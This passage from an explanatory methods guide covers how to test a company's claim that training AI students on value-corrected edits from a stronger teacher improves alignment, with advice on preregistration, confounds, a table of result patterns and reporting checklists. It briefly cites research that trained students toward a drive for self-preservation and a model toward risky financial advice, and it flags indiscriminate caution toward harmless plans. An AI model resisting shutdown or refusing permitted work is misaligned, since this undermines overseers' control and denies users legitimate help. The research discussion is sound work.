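The four training sets should contain the same prompts and about the same number of tokens. If a common target length doesn't achieve this, the company can train longer on the shorter set and see whether the gap closes. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) did this with two mathematics datasets used for on-policy distillation. Increasing the training text for the weaker dataset from 1.2 to 16.1 million tokens raised the student's mathematics score only from 31.2 to 31.6. The other dataset gave 42.8 with a similar number of tokens, so the amount of text didn't explain the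 difference.

If an edit fails the quality check, the company should drop that prompt from all four sets, as in the earlier comparisons. Otherwise the stronger teacher may supply more examples, and *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* found that this was the main source of stronger teachers' gains.

The company should also fix its analysis before it sees any results. Five students allow ten pairwise comparisons, and having several scales, judges and subsets of cases to choose from would give the company many chances to find a flattering result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its datasets, model settings, exclusion rules, outcomes and thresholds before some of the models it would test existed. The company's plan should also name its main comparisons, the scale, the number of training runs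 and the smallest effect that would matter. The company shouldn't use a test for interaction to decide whether to report averages or separate effects, which Kahan and colleagues warn can introduce bias.

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) compares four versions of a robot-control model in a two-factor design. All four trained on the same 2,791 rounds of experience, but the training text varied in whether it included lessons from memory and whether it included the teacher's reasoning. Tu registered the hypotheses and main tests before training and required a gain of at least 10 points. The main comparison showed a gain of 1 point, but the test turned out to be too weak to detect a 10-point gain reliably. Because the result was inconclusive, Tu rightly withdrew the claim instead of declaring it refuted.

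### What the teacher's 8 points could mean

The stronger teacher may have taught its students a general skill in spotting dangers, which would be imported capability. That skill could carry over to the test, but facts about medicines probably don't explain the result, since the test covers other topics.

The teacher may also have been better at writing value edits, for example by objecting more clearly or by missing fewer bad recommendations. This can't explain the 6-point drop with neutral edits, but the interval for that drop barely excluded zero even before allowing for variation between runs. If the drop is real, the teacher may have passed on its caution through edits that were supposed to be neutral.

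De la Fuente and Conmy trained students to show concern for animals or a drive for self-preservation. Training on the teacher's rewrites strengthened these traits more than training on the student's own rewrites, but it also lowered the student's science scores more. A better alignment score after training with a stronger teacher is therefore not enough to show that the student gained capability.

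The most useful next measurement is to rerun the same 500 cases with the danger stated in one neutral sentence, which needs no new training. If the effect of teacher strength falls from 8 points to near zero while that of value content stays near 16, teacher strength mainly helped the students notice dangers. Asking the untrained student many times to name the dangers would then show whether it already had that ability. If the 8 points remain, noticing doesn't explain them, and the company should compare the quality of the two sets of value edits and run the neutral-prompt control for trait transfer.

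The company's claim is partly right. Value edits lowered violations by about 16 points on average, and by about 14 without a stronger teacher, so imported capability can't explain most of the improvement. The evidence doesn't support attributing the other 8 points to values. Some of the 16 points could also come from elicited capability or indiscriminate caution, so the company still needs conditional rates and harmless versions of the cases. If the judge's verdicts depend on tone, it also needs the restyled-draft control.

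### Reading other patterns

| Result | Conclusion it permits | Cheapest next check |
|---|---|---|
| Value edits help about equally whoever writes them, and the stronger teacher adds little | The gain doesn't need the stronger teacher's knowledge | Calculate conditional rates from the saved answers |
| Value edits and the stronger teacher both help | Value content matters, but the teacher's contribution is unexplained | Rerun the cases with the danger stated |
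| The stronger teacher helps equally with both kinds of edit, and value edits add nothing | The corrected values don't explain the gain | Give the existing students the neutral exam |
| Value edits help only when the stronger teacher writes them | The student may edit badly, or the teacher's edits may contain new facts | Read a sample of both sets of edits |
| All four students improve equally on the untrained one | Something common to all the training explains the gain | Count refusals and unfinished answers |
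| Violations fall, but objections to harmless plans rise | The student has become more cautious, not clearly better aligned | Separate outright refusals from useful warnings |
| The effect is large in one training run and small in another | Its size is uncertain | Repeat the two most important training runs |
| The estimate is near zero with a wide interval | Nothing, including that there is no effect | Collect more answers to each case |

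A wide interval still tells readers something. On a model trained to give risky financial advice, Epifano found that correcting bad examples led to 14.9 points less misalignment than deleting them, with an interval from 3.4 to 26.4 based on three training runs per condition. Readers can see that correction helped and that the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A published claim about training on corrections should report:

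- the violation rate of every student, including the untrained one, with the number of cases
- the average effects, the separate effects and the interaction, with 95% intervals and the scale used
- the number of training runs and the result of each
- how many cases were independent, how many answers each student gave, and whether the analysis was paired
- which models wrote, filtered and graded the text, and how they are related
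- the number of examples and tokens in each training set, and how many prompts the developer dropped
- every student's results on the capability tests and on harmless versions of the cases
- what the developer fixed before training and what it changed afterwards
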